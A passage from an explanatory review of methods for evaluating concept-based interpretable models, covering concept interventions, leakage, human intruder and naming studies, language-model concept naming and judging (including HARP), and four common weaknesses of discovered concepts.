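In an intervention, someone changes a concept's value by hand and observes how the prediction responds. In *Concept Embedding Models*, for example, an expert who sees that a concept is present can raise its probability from 0.1 to 1. The model then uses only the embedding for "present" instead of a mixture that is 90% the embedding for "absent". If the model relies on its concepts as intended, such corrections should make it more accurate.

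Nobody knows the correct value of an unnamed concept, so De Santis and colleagues could not test concepts by correcting them. Instead, they switched concepts on or off at random, with increasing probability, and measured the loss of accuracy. When they switched a concept on, they also replaced its embedding with the concept's prototype. LCBM lost a lot of accuracy on five of the seven data sets but responded weakly on skin lesions and on even and odd digits. They write that accuracy on the digits fell "only to 50%". But guessing between two equally common classes also gives 50%, so this drop is not evidence that the concepts hardly matter.

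A large drop shows that the classifier uses the concepts, but not what they mean. The four scrambled digit concepts would pass easily, because changing any of them can change the predicted digit. Swapping many values at once also creates combinations that never occur, such as an image with nine digits in the same place. If two concepts carry the same information, switching one off may have no effect even though the model uses both.

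Leakage can make even a correct intervention harmful. In the example with A and B, a classifier can predict the class from the score for A alone. If only B is present, that score is 0.4 and the classifier correctly answers 1. If an expert then sees that A is absent and sets its score to 0, the classifier wrongly answers 0. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage scores were good predictors of how different models respond to interventions.

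Researchers can also use held-back labels to correct discovered concepts. This is a stricter test than random swapping, because a correction only helps if the concept roughly matches its label. Hill and colleagues ran this test using their concept bank. Correcting the finer concepts usually made the model more accurate, although some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. In the control network without labels for those concepts, corrections could also reduce accuracy.

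### Asking people

De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people 18 questions each, half about concepts from LCBM and half about concepts from BotCL. The participants were mostly in their twenties, and more of them were men than women. There were three tasks:

- Among five images, find the intruder that doesn't belong to the concept.
- Given four images of a concept, choose another that fits. The wrong options came from other concepts of the same model.
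- Name the concept shown in a set of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

In the first two tasks, participants could also answer "none", which counted as a mistake. Naming had no right answer, so the researchers used a language model to convert the names into lists of numbers, then compared the lists to measure how similar the names were.

LCBM did better on all three tasks than BotCL, the only method it was compared with. Its largest advantages were 25% in finding intruders, 64% in choosing a fitting image, and 0.35 in the similarity of names. The study did not include human-labelled concepts, which would have shown how well people do when a concept definitely has a name.

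Naming a concept also requires more understanding than picking out the intruder. In one published example, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so two participants could give the right answer while having different concepts in mind. Naming is the better test of whether a concept has one obvious meaning because it would expose that disagreement.

All three tasks used images from the models' concept dictionaries, which show the seven images that activate each concept most strongly. A concept may look clear in these images even though unrelated images also activate it. For example, a photograph of a turtle activated a truck concept. A test with randomly chosen images that activate the concept would be harder but closer to how people would use the explanations.

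### Names from language models

Asking people to name thousands of concepts is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models instead. Hill and colleagues used CLIP to name the concepts they found in ImageNet photographs, then had 20 people check the names. Participants judged that the name was an example of the broader concept, or the same thing, in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. When shown images that the method had labelled with a concept, they agreed that the image showed the named concept in 54.8% of cases and disagreed in 38.7%. For random images, they agreed in 0.9%. The names are much better than chance, but they would often mislead users.

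De Santis and colleagues point out that models trained on images and text name concepts best in areas their training covered, but unsupervised concepts are most useful where such training is lacking.

For text, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested methods that turn a language model's activations into lists of named concepts. They averaged the activations over a whole passage, either a summary of a US bill or a short Wikipedia text, and asked each method for the passage's five main concepts. Another language model then acted as judge and scored the lists on three properties:

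- Coverage is how well the list as a whole represents the main concepts of the passage.
- Importance is how much each named concept matters to the passage.
- Redundancy is the share of names that nearly repeat an earlier one, such as "Fishing" after "Fisheries".

A repeated name has its importance set to zero. If all five names would have an importance of 0.8 but one is a repeat, the average falls to 0.64.

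Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, HARP, requires no training. An agent looks up stored activations similar to the given one, reads the texts they came from, suggests a concept, removes that concept's direction from the activation and searches again. HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of a sparse autoencoder and of an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Redundancy stayed below about 0.10 for HARP and the sparse autoencoder, but the oracle's reached 0.24 on the bills and 0.31 on Wikipedia, even though it was instructed to give distinct concepts. HARP did badly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal texts, and adding more fixed this.

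These scores measure whether the names suit the passage. The judge compares the names with the text, or with concepts that people wrote down for it, so a high score doesn't show that the language model uses those concepts to produce its output. The judge can also overlook the same things as the model that chose the names. The paper describes scoring against the passage as more subjective than scoring against human annotations, but more flexible, because it can credit concepts that the annotators left out. HARP scored highest on both measures.

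### Four common weaknesses

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists four weaknesses of models that learn concepts from class labels alone.

Discovered concepts can be spurious, reflecting accidents of the data. In one reported case, a model trained on dashboard camera images learned concepts dominated by the background and ignored red lights. Accuracy and completeness don't reveal this problem, because a misleading background can predict the class well on similar data. People can notice it by looking at the images behind each concept. An intervention then shows whether the prediction depends on the concept, and new images with a different background show how much harm that dependence does.

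Naming tests most directly detect ambiguous meaning, since participants give different names to the same images. Intruder tests detect ambiguity less reliably, and information measures cannot detect it.

The survey uses "fidelity" to mean how far examples of the same class share their concepts, whereas elsewhere it means agreement between a formula and a network. Sinha and Zhang cite work in which examples of the same class often had completely different concepts, even though the predictions were accurate. None of the scores above measures this overlap directly, but it is easy to calculate. If one truck activates concepts 1, 4 and 7 and another activates 1, 4 and 9, they share two of the four concepts activated between them, an overlap of 0.5. A high overlap doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because a model with one concept for each class would always score 1 and explain nothing.

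The last weakness is a loss of accuracy, which Sinha and Zhang attribute mainly to the strict penalties that keep concepts interpretable. Comparing the model with an ordinary network of the same size reveals the loss, and the completeness score provides a similar comparison for concepts found in an already trained network. Some models avoid the loss by adding a side channel, a connection from the input to the prediction that bypasses the concepts. These models can do well in the comparison even if their concepts contribute little. Interventions can expose this, because a model that relies on its side channel will give nearly the same answers with all its concepts switched off.
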